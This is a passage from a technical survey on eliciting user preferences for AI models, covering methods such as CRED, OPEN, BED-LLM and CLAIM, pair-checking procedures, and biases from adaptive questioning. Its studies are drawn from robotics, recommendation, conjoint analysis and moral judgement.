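4. It calculates the information gain for every pair of these paths and records the best pair.
5. It repeats these steps for a fixed number of settings, then shows the person the best pair found in any of them.
6. It updates the posterior with the answer and starts again.

The third step makes the paths differ because of what each possible customer prefers. If one hates grass and another hates long routes, their best paths will differ wherever the map forces a choice between crossing grass and taking a longer route.

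In the first version's tests, with ten simulated users, CRED converged within 15 questions, compared with about 25 for the next best method. On unfamiliar small grid maps, robots using the weights CRED learned fell short of the best possible reward by 0.7% on average, compared with 4.4% for the next best method.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to a simulated moon lander and a robot arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table. For the arm, the computer rearranges the objects. After at most about 20 questions, the correlation between the estimated and true rewards was 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the arm and 0.906 for the delivery robot. Removing either the search over surroundings or the comparison of possible users made learning slower or less accurate.

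They also asked 25 people to answer six questions per task with each of three methods. The table shows the median results.

| Measure | CRED | Random paths in random surroundings | Variations on the current best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true rewards, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true rewards, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

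CRED's advantages were statistically significant except for its accuracy advantage over random paths in the coffee task. The researchers told participants that the robot should avoid electronics on the table and asphalt on the roads, so participants did not have to work out their own preferences. The study therefore shows that people can communicate a known preference through questions about imagined surroundings, but not whether they would choose the same way on a real street.

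CRED maximises ordinary information gain, so it does not isolate one preference by itself, and its two paths may differ in length and several surfaces at once. Tung and colleagues designed it to work with other scores, so a designer could instead score questions by how much they reveal about the target preference, and reject any setting in which the two paths differ too much in other attributes.

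Some attributes still cannot be varied alone. If two routes are equally long, the one that crosses less grass must cross more of another surface. The designer has to choose that surface, and the answer will reveal a preference between it and grass.

### Generating images

*PrefGen* (Helbling, Rozell and colleagues, 2023) generated images for such questions before these methods did. It was based on the observation that people cannot put a number on how angry a face looks but can tell which of two faces looks angrier. The system chose two sets of attribute values, such as age and head position, and an image generator turned them into two faces. Like Info-Synth, *PrefGen* could calculate the values directly instead of searching a fixed collection.

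In 20 trials of 30 questions, the method found the preferred values with very little error. But a simulated user answered every question by comparing the attribute values rather than the faces, so the results would have been the same even if making a face older had also made it look sadder.

Newer systems edit existing images. *RePair* (2026), which creates training examples for search engines, generates several candidates for each small edit and selects one. It uses a language model for texts and a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, for images. Generating spare candidates is affordable for texts too, since Reber and colleagues paid only about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

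### Checking a pair before using it

In any medium, the designer should check the finished options rather than rely on the instruction that produced them. For the sources contrast, the assistant could generate four candidate pairs and put each through the following steps.

To check that two options differ only where intended, a designer can measure every attribute in both. A program can count words and detect a source list, but less concrete attributes need a trained model. *PrefPalette* (2025) has a large language model write versions of a response with more or less of an attribute, then trains a small model to score how strongly any text shows that attribute.

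The designer also needs a limit on how much leakage to accept:

largest acceptable leak = acceptable error in the target weight / largest plausible weight of the leaking attribute

If an error of 0.1 in the weight on sources is acceptable, and the user might lose up to 0.5 in utility per minute, the reading times can differ by at most 0.2 minutes, or 12 seconds.

**2. Asking judges what changed.** Measurements cover only the attributes on the designer's list. Judges who see both options without knowing the target can notice other differences, such as a missing finding or a friendlier tone. They should first describe every difference they see, then say which one stands out most. If they don't mention the intended difference (here, sources), it may be too faint for the user to notice. If they mention something else, the pair probably also differs in a way the designer didn't intend.

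A few judges cannot rule out a leak. If none of ten people notices a second difference, as many as 26% of readers might still notice one (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Language models are cheaper judges, but a model that judges its own edits may miss unintended changes that it habitually makes. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation* used one model to edit the texts and another to judge each rewrite. The second model was given the target, so it could confirm that the edit had worked, but a judge who isn't told the target is a better test for leaks.

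**3. Swapping the order.** People and language models may favour the option they see first. Suppose this adds 0.4 to the first option's utility, and the true utility gap between the summary with sources and the one without is 1.0. Test readers would then pick the summary with sources 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. In log-odds, these figures are 1.4 and 0.6. Their average, 1.0, is the true gap, and half their difference, 0.4, is the order effect. The user should not see the same pair twice, so the assistant should randomise the order from question to question.

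**4. Use, adjust or reject the pair.** The four candidates might come out like this:

| Candidate | Extra reading time | Other differences | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 minute | None | Adjust |
| B | 0.1 minutes | None | Use |
| C | 0.1 minutes | Wording is more technical | Reject |
| D | None | One finding is missing | Reject |

Candidate D would have passed the first step because the language model made room for the sources by cutting something not on the list of attributes. Candidate B is the best choice because its leak changes the gap by only 0.025 for the running user.

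If the assistant had only candidate A, it could still use the pair by entering the measured difference vector (+1, +1, 0) into the choice model. The gap is the sources weight plus the weight per minute, so the assistant can calculate the sources weight as 1.0 + 0.25 = 1.25. This works well when it already knows the weight per minute. If that weight could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0, the same gap means the sources weight could be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5, and the assistant should first ask about reading time alone.

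Adjusting with an average from other people is riskier. *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates one from comparisons in which one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The longer response won 73% of them, an advantage of 0.99 in log-odds. Suppose the source list had added four minutes to the six-minute summary. The running user's gap would be 1.25 − 1 = 0.25. Subtracting 0.99 for the supposed appeal of length would give −0.74, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that the user dislikes sources. The right correction for this user is to add back the 1 lost to the extra length.

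Rejecting pairs can skew the set that remains. If source lists stay short only in summaries of simple papers, the remaining pairs will all be about simple papers, but the user may care more about sources when a paper is complicated. The designer should compare the rejected pairs with the accepted ones and, if they differ in subject or length, repair some of the rejected pairs by hand.

Whether the extra minute matters also depends on how the assistant will use the answer. If its source lists always take a minute to read, the net value of 1.0 correctly predicts whether this user wants them, and candidate A needs no correction. If the assistant might later put the sources behind a link that takes no time to read, it needs the value of the sources alone, 1.25.

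## Putting the question in words

Once the assistant has two suitable options, it still has to word the question. It could also skip the options and ask about the attribute directly.

Suppose the assistant asks, "Do you want thorough summaries?" The user in the running example might take "thorough" to mean that a summary lists its sources, takes longer to read or uses more technical wording. They like sources but dislike long or technical summaries, so they could reasonably say yes or no. Either way, the assistant would not know which attribute the answer was about. The table shows three ways to rewrite the question.

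| Form | Wording | What an error-free answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "Do you want a list of sources at the end of each summary?" | Whether the user thinks they like source lists, at whatever length they imagine |
| One-attribute contrast | "Both of these summaries take six minutes to read and use plain wording. Only the first lists its sources. Which do you prefer?" | Whether the user likes sources in short, plain summaries |
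| Trade-off question | "The first summary lists its sources and takes ten minutes to read. The second has no sources and takes six. Both use plain wording. Which do you prefer?" | Whether sources are worth more or less than four minutes |

The direct question is the quickest, and it works even when the assistant cannot produce two summaries that differ only in their sources. But the user must understand the words as the designer meant them and know what they would choose. Showing the user a pair of contrasting summaries makes clear what the words mean, but the assistant can't learn the reason for a choice from the choice alone. The assistant can combine the two methods by asking which summary the user prefers and then asking why.

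### Asking which attribute mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, tried combining two questions on a simulated car that was learning how a person wanted it to drive. The system showed two manoeuvres and asked which one the person preferred. It then asked which attribute, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for the preference. The researchers called this follow-up a feature query.

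Their answer model gives each attribute a contribution, which is its weight multiplied by the size of the difference between the options. People usually name the attribute with the largest contribution, but sometimes make mistakes:

P(user names attribute f) = e^(β × contribution of f) / sum of e^(β × contribution) over all attributes

Here, β is how consistently people name the right attribute. Suppose β is 1 and the user in the running example has chosen between two summaries. The chosen summary has sources and takes four minutes less to read than the other, which has none. Sources contribute 1.25, the saved minutes contribute 1, and wording, which is the same in both, contributes 0. The model predicts that the user will name sources 48% of the time, reading time 38% and wording 14%.

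The answer to a follow-up question can separate two attributes that the choice alone could not. In the update by hand, the assistant's probabilities that the sources weight was the high one and that reading time mattered were both 0.557 after the choice. If the user then names sources, the first probability rises to 0.690 and the second falls to 0.472. A sources contrast without a follow-up raised the probability of the higher sources weight only from 0.5 to 0.580.

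In simulations with up to 40 questions, the system learned the weights faster when it asked the follow-up, whether or not the simulated drivers made mistakes. Ten students then answered 20 questions with the follow-up and 20 without it. The system learned a driving style from each set, and the students compared the two styles in ten new traffic situations. They preferred the one learned with the follow-up 74% of the time.

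The extra answer may not explain the whole improvement. In a pilot with a few people, choice consistency was 5.65 with the follow-up and 1.6 without it. Basu and colleagues suggest the difference arose because their system chose pairs that differed in very few attributes when it planned to ask why, which made the choices easier. The comparison also counts a two-part question as one question, although it takes more effort to answer.

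People do not always know why they prefer something, so the students could skip the follow-up. In a simulation with one set of true weights, allowing "I don't know" raised the probability that the system assigned to nearly correct weights from 0.6 to 0.8 after 40 questions. When the system also tried to predict which follow-ups people would skip, that probability fell to 0.23. The researchers had expected the prediction to help, and they suspect that it interacted badly with volume removal, the score they used to choose questions.

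Combined questions also did well in a simulation of film recommendation. Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, showed simulated users five films at a time and compared three kinds of question:

- An item question asked which of the films the user preferred.
- An attribute question asked whether the user would like something with more or less of an attribute, such as more or less thought-provoking, than these films.
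- A combined question asked the user to pick a film and then say whether they wanted more or less of the attribute than that film had.

Over 20 questions, the combined form led to the best recommendations, followed by the item question. The attribute question did about as well as the others at first but soon stopped helping, because the system had only five attributes to ask about.

### Words with more than one meaning

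"Thought-provoking" is a soft attribute, meaning that people have no agreed definition for deciding which films have it or how much. The film system learned the term's meaning from tags viewers had given films. It represented each film as a list of numbers and looked for the direction in which tagged films differed from untagged ones. For 164 common tags on the film site MovieLens, the resulting score ranked a tagged film above an untagged one about 73% of the time.

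With a definition this rough, a system should not treat an answer about the attribute as precise. Biyik and colleagues simulated users whose meaning of each word differed somewhat from the system's estimate. The system's recommendations were 10–15% higher in quality when it allowed for this uncertainty than when it treated its definition as correct.

Their method assumes that one true meaning exists for everyone. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, assume the opposite and define softness as the extent to which a description allows several valid interpretations. They studied 50 descriptions of school essays. One required an introduction, a body and a conclusion, while another required ideas that were "well argued".

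Sixty-two people each explained how they would interpret or measure ten of the descriptions. They then learned the definition of softness and rated ten other descriptions from 1 to 5. Descriptions with more distinct interpretations also got higher softness ratings, with a correlation of 0.73. Individual ratings varied a lot, so a designer should not rely on one colleague's opinion that a word is clear.

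Participants also rated descriptions as a conversation about them progressed. When each answer made the description more specific, softness fell by an average of 1.94 points. When a later answer contradicted an earlier one, softness fell from 3.02 to 2.00 and then rose to 3.53.

The researchers also built an automatic measure of softness:

1. A language model writes ten short interpretations of the description, each saying how a reader would check it.
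2. Another model turns each interpretation into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The computer calculates the effective number of different meanings, which is 1 if all ten are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common.
4. It converts this number into a score from 0 to 100.

Suppose that four interpretations of "thorough" are about length, four are about sources and two are about technical detail. If the interpretations within each group are identical and the groups have nothing in common, the effective number of interpretations is 2.9. Across the 50 essay descriptions, the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.74 with people's ratings.

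Holter and colleagues then used the measure to guide a chatbot that turns descriptions into attributes a computer can calculate. The chatbot asked for clarification when a description was vague and proposed a calculation when it was specific enough. Thirty-two people used this chatbot for 15 minutes and an ordinary one for another 15. They did not feel significantly better able to express what they meant with one than with the other, and the effort was about the same.

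Asking more questions did not reliably make the descriptions clearer, either. The softness score fell after 48% of answers and rose after 46%. One participant explained "strong reasoning" in increasing detail, adding requirements about evidence and credible sources, and the score rose from 39 to 62. The calculations were also often crude. Most relied on fixed lists of words, and 38% gave a zero to more than half of the essays in a test sample.

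The measure is therefore more useful for checking a question before the user sees it. If "thorough" gets a high score, the designer can replace it with an attribute the user can observe, such as a source list. When it is unclear which meaning matters, the assistant can show one contrast for length, one for sources and one for technical wording, so the user doesn't have to define the word.

### What people say they want and what they reward

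Even when the words are clear, people may not choose the way they say they would. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared stated priorities with ratings in PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Participants first rated how important seven attributes were to them, including factuality, safety and creativity. They then held up to seven conversations each. At the start of each one, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

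The researchers measured 12 features of each response's text. They chose seven to approximate the attributes in the survey, and the survey had not mentioned the other five. They then estimated how each feature was related to the ratings, comparing only responses to the same prompt and allowing for which model had written each one. The table shows the change in rating for an increase of one standard deviation in some of these features.

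| Feature of the response | Change in rating (points) | Matching attribute in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | None |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 | Helpfulness |
| Refusals and disclaimers | −2.14 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | None |
| Coherence | +1.58 | Good writing |
| Cautions and caveats | +0.05 | Safety |

Length had the strongest relationship with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Stated priorities were poor predictors of the weight people gave to the measured features. A person whose stated priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher gave the matching feature 0.09 points more weight on average, which is not significantly different from zero.

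Poor measurements may be part of the reason. For example, the researchers approximated factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, but this count was almost unrelated to how factual people thought a response was. They then tried a measure based on how other participants had judged each model's responses. With this measure, people gave higher ratings to models that were strong on the attributes they had called important. The average effect was 0.93 points, compared with −0.06 when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong attribute. So the stated priorities were informative, but about broad impressions of a model. The researchers caution that averaging over many people's judgements may also have made this measure look better.

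People's relative priorities among the seven attributes did not significantly predict how much each person cared about length. One reason may be that people judged longer responses to be more factual. Someone who asks for factual answers may therefore reward long ones without realising it.

Participants' written comments about length were more informative. They could leave comments after each conversation, and the researchers searched these for requests for shorter or longer answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The estimated difference between someone who always asked for shorter answers and someone who never mentioned length was about six points, slightly more than the average effect of length. The relationship held when the researchers used only comments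 from earlier conversations. It was absent for comments about the same conversation, and the search missed most indirect requests, so the exact size is uncertain.

PRISM also allows a test of "why" questions. After each conversation, participants rated how much each of the seven attributes had mattered in choosing their favourite response. These ratings had a standardised association of 0.55 with how well participants thought the response did on that attribute, but only 0.03 with the matching text feature. People can apparently report their impression of a response without knowing which features produced it. A feature query should therefore offer concrete answers such as "it was shorter" or "it listed its sources", not "it was more factual".

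Better information about a person improved predictions only slightly. A model that used the same weights for everyone put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding each person's comments raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and no method of adding their stated priorities detectably improved it. Switching to a more flexible model, still with no personal information, added 1.11 points. People did differ, but a median of six conversations per person was too little data to estimate individual weights well.

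The study cannot show that length itself caused the higher ratings, because longer responses probably also contained more information. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people directly about length and other observable features, but have not tested whether the answers predict people's choices. The summary assistant could reasonably ask "Would you like shorter summaries?" and then check the answer by having the person choose between two summaries that differ only in length.

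### Letting a language model ask

A designer can write a few questions by hand, but an assistant that handles many topics has to generate its own. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 for this and called the method generative active task elicitation. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and prompted it for a question that was informative but easy to answer. It wrote yes-or-no questions, open-ended questions or examples for the person to judge. After five minutes, GPT-4 used the conversation to predict the person's answers to new cases.

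The quality of each question depends on the model's judgement, because the method doesn't calculate how useful a question is. The researchers tested it with 388 people on three tasks (recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal bread, and deciding which email addresses are valid). For the main baseline, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences. The yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs in all three tasks, although the difference was not statistically significant in the ethics task. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

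The paragraphs people wrote sometimes contradicted their later choices. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". A list of rules is hard to write because the person has to think of every exception in advance, while a question can present an exception directly.

### OPEN

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, kept the language model for the wording but used information gain to choose the question. Their system, OPEN, works as follows:

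1. GPT-4 lists ten attributes that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. The system turns the ranking into a prior, with more uncertainty about the weights of the attributes at the top.
3. It calculates the expected information gain for every possible pair of options, where each option has exactly two of the ten attributes.
4. GPT-4 turns the best pair into a question in ordinary language, with an example article for each option.
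5. The system updates the weights with the person's answer and repeats steps 3 to 5.
6. For a new article, GPT-4 determines which attributes it has, and the system uses the learned weights to predict the person's choice.

About 40 people tried each version of the system for five minutes and then chose one newspaper article from each of 15 pairs. OPEN's questions improved the predictions more than comparisons that GPT-4 chose by itself. The wording also mattered. In a version that showed the same pairs as lists of attributes, people had to work out for themselves what the options meant. The predictions were significantly worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

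Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten attributes by importance and tried to predict their choices from the ranking. These predictions were less accurate than those based on the weights OPEN had learned from people's answers. A ranking shows which attribute matters more but not by how much, and people's choices may not match the priorities they state.

OPEN cannot pose a one-attribute contrast, because both options always have the same number of attributes. Its ten attributes allow 990 different pairs. In 360 of them, the options share one attribute, so the question is a trade-off between two others. In the remaining 630, all four attributes differ. A designer who wants to isolate an exchange rate could limit the system to the 360 trade-offs. To find out whether someone likes an attribute at all, the designer would have to allow options with different numbers of attributes.

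### BED-LLM

OPEN can only choose from comparisons between fixed attributes. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, calculated information gain for questions in free-form language. In each round, the system takes these steps:

1. The language model suggests a varied set of hypotheses about what it is trying to learn, such as the person's preferences. The system removes any that conflict with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely.
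2. The model writes several candidate questions.
3. For each hypothesis, the model predicts how likely each answer to each question would be.
4. The system calculates the information gain of each question from these predictions and asks the best one.
5. It adds the answer to the conversation and starts again.

The second part of the first step is necessary because language models often generate hypotheses that contradict what the person has already said. The researchers illustrate the calculation with the game 20 Questions, in which the system has to identify a famous person already known to be male and born in the 20th century.

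| Candidate question | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Uncertainty if the person were known (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The question about metal scores badly because its answer would be hard to predict even if the system knew who the person was. Vague questions about preferences have the same fault. Suppose a user is equally likely to want sources or not want them. If 90% of users who want sources and 10% of those who don't would say yes to "Do you want a source list?", the answer gives 0.53 bits of information about which group the user is in. If the figures for "Do you want thorough summaries?" are 70% and 50%, because people understand "thorough" differently,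 the answer gives only 0.03 bits.

These figures come from the language model's predictions, so the score can miss vague wording. If the model consistently interprets "thorough" as "with sources", it will predict clear answers, and the vague question will get a high score. Checking for vague wording first could help catch this mistake.

Choudhury and colleagues compared their method with simply telling the same language model to ask a question. Across different models and versions of 20 Questions, their method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points and never lowered it. It also improved film recommendations, even when the answers came from a different model than the one making the predictions. In 20 Questions, however, the answers are facts, such as a famous person's nationality, whereas a user's answer about their own taste can be wrong or change with the wording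 of the question.

### Training a model to ask

Calculating information gain for every candidate takes many calls to a language model. An alternative is to train a model to ask good questions without the calculation. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, created training data by taking complete profiles of film viewers apart:

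1. A large language model splits a profile into separate facts and orders them from general, such as favourite genres, to specific, such as a lack of interest in animated musicals.
2. It writes a question that would reveal each fact.
3. The system removes the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, and records the question that would recover each one.
4. A smaller model learns to produce the recorded question when it sees only the facts that are left.

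In a conversation, the smaller model works in the opposite direction, starting with an empty profile and asking about general preferences before specific ones. It chooses questions by this order rather than by calculating the value of each one. After this training, the model asked more effective questions and recovered more of the viewers' profiles.

However, the answers came from another language model that could read the complete profile. This simulated user said "I don't know" when the profile did not contain an answer, but nothing in the setup would make its answers differ from its choices. The test therefore measures how well the model can recover a written description, which may differ from what the person would choose. The broad opening questions also do not isolate a preference, since someone who says they like action films may like the special effects, the heroes or the fast pace.

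### CLAIM

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, estimate the value of a question from how much it reduces disagreement between language models. They also use this disagreement to decide whether to ask at all. To create training data, the system does the following:

1. Five different language models answer the user's request, and the system groups answers that have similar meanings.
2. It calculates the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all five answers mean the same thing.
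3. If the request needs clarification, a language model writes three questions about different missing details and makes up an answer to each.
4. The five models answer the request again with each added detail, and the system recalculates the entropy.
5. It keeps the question that lowered the entropy most.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a paper, and three models write short summaries, one writes a long one and one writes a technical one. The entropy of this split is 1.37 bits. If the user says whether they want sources and the models then split four to one, the entropy falls to 0.72 bits, so the question about sources is worth 0.65 bits. If the user instead gives their reading time and all five models write similar summaries, the entropy falls to zero, so that question is worth the full 1.37 bits.

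This score measures how much a question would help the models agree, which may not be what matters to the user. If all five models leave out sources by default, a question about sources cannot lower the entropy because they already agree, so the system would not learn that this user wants sources. A designer with a target preference should therefore choose the question by what it reveals about that preference.

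The researchers used about 10,000 examples to train a model with 8 billion parameters to talk to users without the help of the other models. Another language model then judged whether its questions were about the right missing detail. On the first of three test sets, before a final round of reinforcement learning, 55% of its questions were about the right detail when the training questions were chosen by the drop in entropy, compared with 43% when they were not.

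The table compares the finished model with ClariLM, an earlier method that used about 120,000 training examples, and with three models with no special training in clarification. It shows the percentage of questions about the right detail.

| Model | ClariLM test set | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2 | 31.6 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.4 | 60.0 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
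| ClariLM | 52.5 | 66.3 | 62.9 |
| CLAIM | 56.8 | 63.2 | 63.7 |

CLAIM did best on two of the test sets and came second to ClariLM on IN3, which consists of vague instructions for tasks. Of the three general models, which had no special training, the small one usually asked about the wrong detail, while the two larger ones came close to CLAIM. Even CLAIM missed the expected detail more than a third of the time. Some of these misses may still have been useful questions, since a request can lack several details at once. The three general models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which may be better at choosing what to ask about.

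The designer can avoid this problem in an isolating question by choosing the attribute before the language model writes anything. In the instruction for the summary assistant, the designer could name sources as the target, state that reading time and wording must stay the same, and ask only for clear phrasing. The designer can then check that the finished question mentions sources, gives the reading time and does not suggest which answer is better.

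## Checking the estimate and deciding when to stop

A system can ask clear questions about well-matched options and still arrive at a wrong estimate, because any answer may contain an error. An adaptive system also uses the answers to choose its next questions, so an early error can affect both the estimate and the evidence the system collects afterwards. The designer has to check for these problems and decide when another question is no longer worth the person's time.

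### How balanced questions inflate small weights

Sawtooth Software's adaptive survey program chose its questions by utility balance, showing two options that seemed about equally attractive given the person's earlier answers. People rated on a graded scale how much more they liked one option than the other. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, showed that this procedure overestimates weights, and small weights by a larger percentage than large ones.

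They proved it for two attributes. Suppose the assistant asks the user in the running example, who values sources at 1.25 and four saved minutes at 1, how much more they like a summary with sources than one that is four minutes shorter. The true difference is 0.25, but the user's answer is too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. The assistant then asks about whichever attribute now seems worth less, because a contrast on that attribute looks more balanced. For simplicity, suppose the second answer is correct. The assistant calculates the other weight from the two answers.

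| Error in the first answer | First answer | Second question is about | Estimate for sources | Estimate for four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.25 in favour of sources | Four minutes | 2.25 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.75 in favour of saved time | Sources | 1.25 | 2 |
| Average | | | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| True value | | | 1.25 | 1 |

Both averages are too high by 0.5, or 40% for sources and 50% for the saved minutes. They imply that sources are worth about 4.7 minutes to this user instead of 5. If the assistant had always asked about the saved minutes second, the two errors would have cancelled and both averages would have been correct.

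In the proof, the two weights are always too high by the same amount if the errors average zero, so the smaller weight has the larger percentage error. Hauser and Toubia compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. A question often looks perfectly balanced because earlier errors have hidden a real difference. The answer then shows a larger difference than the system predicted, so the system tends to raise its weights to fit the answer.

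To see how much this matters in a full survey, Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 people who each answered 20 questions about laptop bags. Everyone had the same ten true weights, and the errors in their answers had a standard deviation of 20. The table shows four of the attributes and how much each weight implies people would pay.

| Attribute | True weight | Estimated weight | Overestimate | True value | Estimated value |
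|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | 11.8 | 18% | $15 | $15 |
| Price ($30 lower) | 20 | 23.6 | 18% | $30 | $30 |
| Mesh pocket | 50 | 55.4 | 11% | $75 | $70 |
| Boot | 100 | 111.6 | 12% | $150 | $142 |

Price has one of the small weights here, so overestimating that weight makes the more important attributes seem worth less money. A manufacturer that could add the boot for $145 should do so, but would decide against it if it relied on these estimates.

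In related simulations, the bias almost disappeared when the program stopped using balance to choose among candidate questions. It also disappeared when the researchers kept the same questions but generated new errors for the answers, which broke the link between errors and questions. Asking more questions did little to reduce the bias, which grew over roughly the first 20 questions and then declined only slightly up to the fortieth.

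In a real survey about laptop bags, Hauser and Toubia also gave 88 people a fixed set of questions and another 80 people adaptive ones. The weights were on average 42% larger in the adaptive group. A handle seemed to be worth $27.91 to that group and $15.54 to the other, so a company considering a $20 handle would have made opposite decisions depending on which group it surveyed. The survey fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because the differences were much larger than in the simulation, small weights were not significantly more inflated than large ones, and the two groups consisted of different people.

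The proof and the simulation both use graded answers. When Hauser and Toubia tested adaptive polyhedral questions that asked only for a choice, the errors did not differ significantly from those with fixed questions. This bias is therefore mainly a risk for designers who ask how strongly a person prefers an option.

### The likelihood reply

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that an analyst who uses the full likelihood can ignore how the system chose its questions. The likelihood is the probability of everything the system observed, for a given set of weights. For two questions it is

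P(answer 1 | question 1, weights) × P(question 2 | question 1, answer 1) × P(answer 2 | question 2, weights)

The middle term does not depend on the weights, because the system picks the second question using only the data it has, which does not include the true weights. The term is therefore the same for every possible user and cancels when Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities.

The reply and the two-attribute proof are compatible because they concern different averages. Hauser and Toubia fix the true weights and average over the errors a person might make. A Bayesian analysis starts from the answers and averages over the users who might have given them. If the prior and the choice model are right, then among users whose weight on sources the assistant estimates at 1.5, the average true weight is 1.5. The assistant in the example had no prior, so it treated an exaggerated first answer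 as accurate.

Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extended the argument from graded answers to choices. Their analysis makes clear how much the reply assumes:

- The first questions do not depend on earlier information about the person that the analysis leaves out.
- The analysis includes every answer that influenced a later question.
- The choice model is correct.
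- The person's preferences stay the same, or the model describes how they change.

Hauser and Toubia's simulation of 1,000 people did not meet the second condition. According to the paper's *Technical Appendix*, the program used people's direct ratings of the attributes to choose its questions, but the estimation left those ratings out. Danaf and colleagues blame the bias on this omission. The omission cannot explain the two-attribute result, in which nothing is left out. But Danaf and colleagues ask whether estimates approach the truth as data accumulate, and the two answers behind that result are very little data.

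A simulation of 10,000 travellers showed the effect of leaving answers out. Each traveller made 16 choices, each time picking one of three monthly transport plans or none. The first two menus were random, and the later ones showed the plans that each traveller seemed most likely to want. The table shows the estimated average weight for access to public transport, whose true value was 1.

| Last menu in the analysis | All menus included | First two menus left out |
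|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.960 | 1.911 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 1.331 |
| 8 | 0.983 | 1.041 |
| 16 | 0.985 | 1.001 |

People who had chosen plans with public transport in the random menus saw more such plans later. Without the first two menus, the analysis could not account for this. The error shrank as people made more choices, although some other estimates were still inaccurate after 16 menus.

The problem arises when an analyst pools many people's answers, and Danaf and colleagues expect it to be worse when tastes differ more. It is not a concern when the analyst estimates each person's weights separately. A company that pools its users' answers should keep all the data that shaped the questions, including a reply to "Do you like source lists?" on a sign-up form.

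### When the choice model is wrong

The third condition is the hardest to meet, because every choice model is a simplification. The earlier user, for example, minds only the minutes beyond 10. Suppose each of those lowers their utility by 0.5. An assistant that assumes a constant weight per minute might keep asking the user to choose between 4-minute and 16-minute summaries, since a large difference gives a clear answer. The user picks the shorter one 95% of the time, which fits a weight of −0.25 per minute. The assistant would then predict that this user picks a 6-minute summary over a 10-minute one 73% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. More answers to the same question would make the assistant more confident in the wrong weight.

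Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied the general form of this problem in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. A correct model can learn from an unrepresentative set of questions because its structure also holds for questions that weren't asked, whereas a wrong model fits the region the questions covered and can be far off elsewhere. In their simulations, the bias from adaptive questioning grew as the model became more wrong and shrank when the model assumed noisier answers. They found the same pattern in a simulated preference experiment.

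Two later methods try to build this caution into the choice of questions. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) also requires a good question to resemble the cases in which the system will use the estimate, and not to magnify the model's errors. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the usual Bayesian update with one that is less distorted by a wrong model, and uses it both to choose questions and to learn from the answers. A simpler option is to assume more noise than seems necessary and mix in some random questions.

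### Moral preferences that change or do not fit the model

Preferences about moral questions may break several of these conditions at once. In an earlier study of who should receive a donated kidney, people answered 60 comparisons in each of ten daily sessions. Many people's weights varied considerably between sessions. Six comparisons appeared in every session, and on some of these, people strayed from their own most common answer 10–18% of the time.

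Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people with such problems. Each simulated person answered up to 50 comparisons, and the researchers tested how well the resulting weights predicted 1,000 new choices. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods, one that chose questions by information gain and one that chose the comparison that looked closest to a tie.

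| Problem | Adaptive questions did better | Adaptive questions did about the same or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences change partway through | With five attributes, using information gain | With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions |
| The person follows if-then rules instead of adding up weights | Slightly, with many attributes, using information gain | With few attributes |
| Attributes interact | When few of them interact | When many of them interact |
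| The person considers attributes missing from the model | When few are missing | When many are missing |
| The person makes errors when comparing the options | Even with large errors, using information gain | With large errors, using near-ties |
| The weights themselves vary from question to question | Only when they vary a little | At almost every other level |

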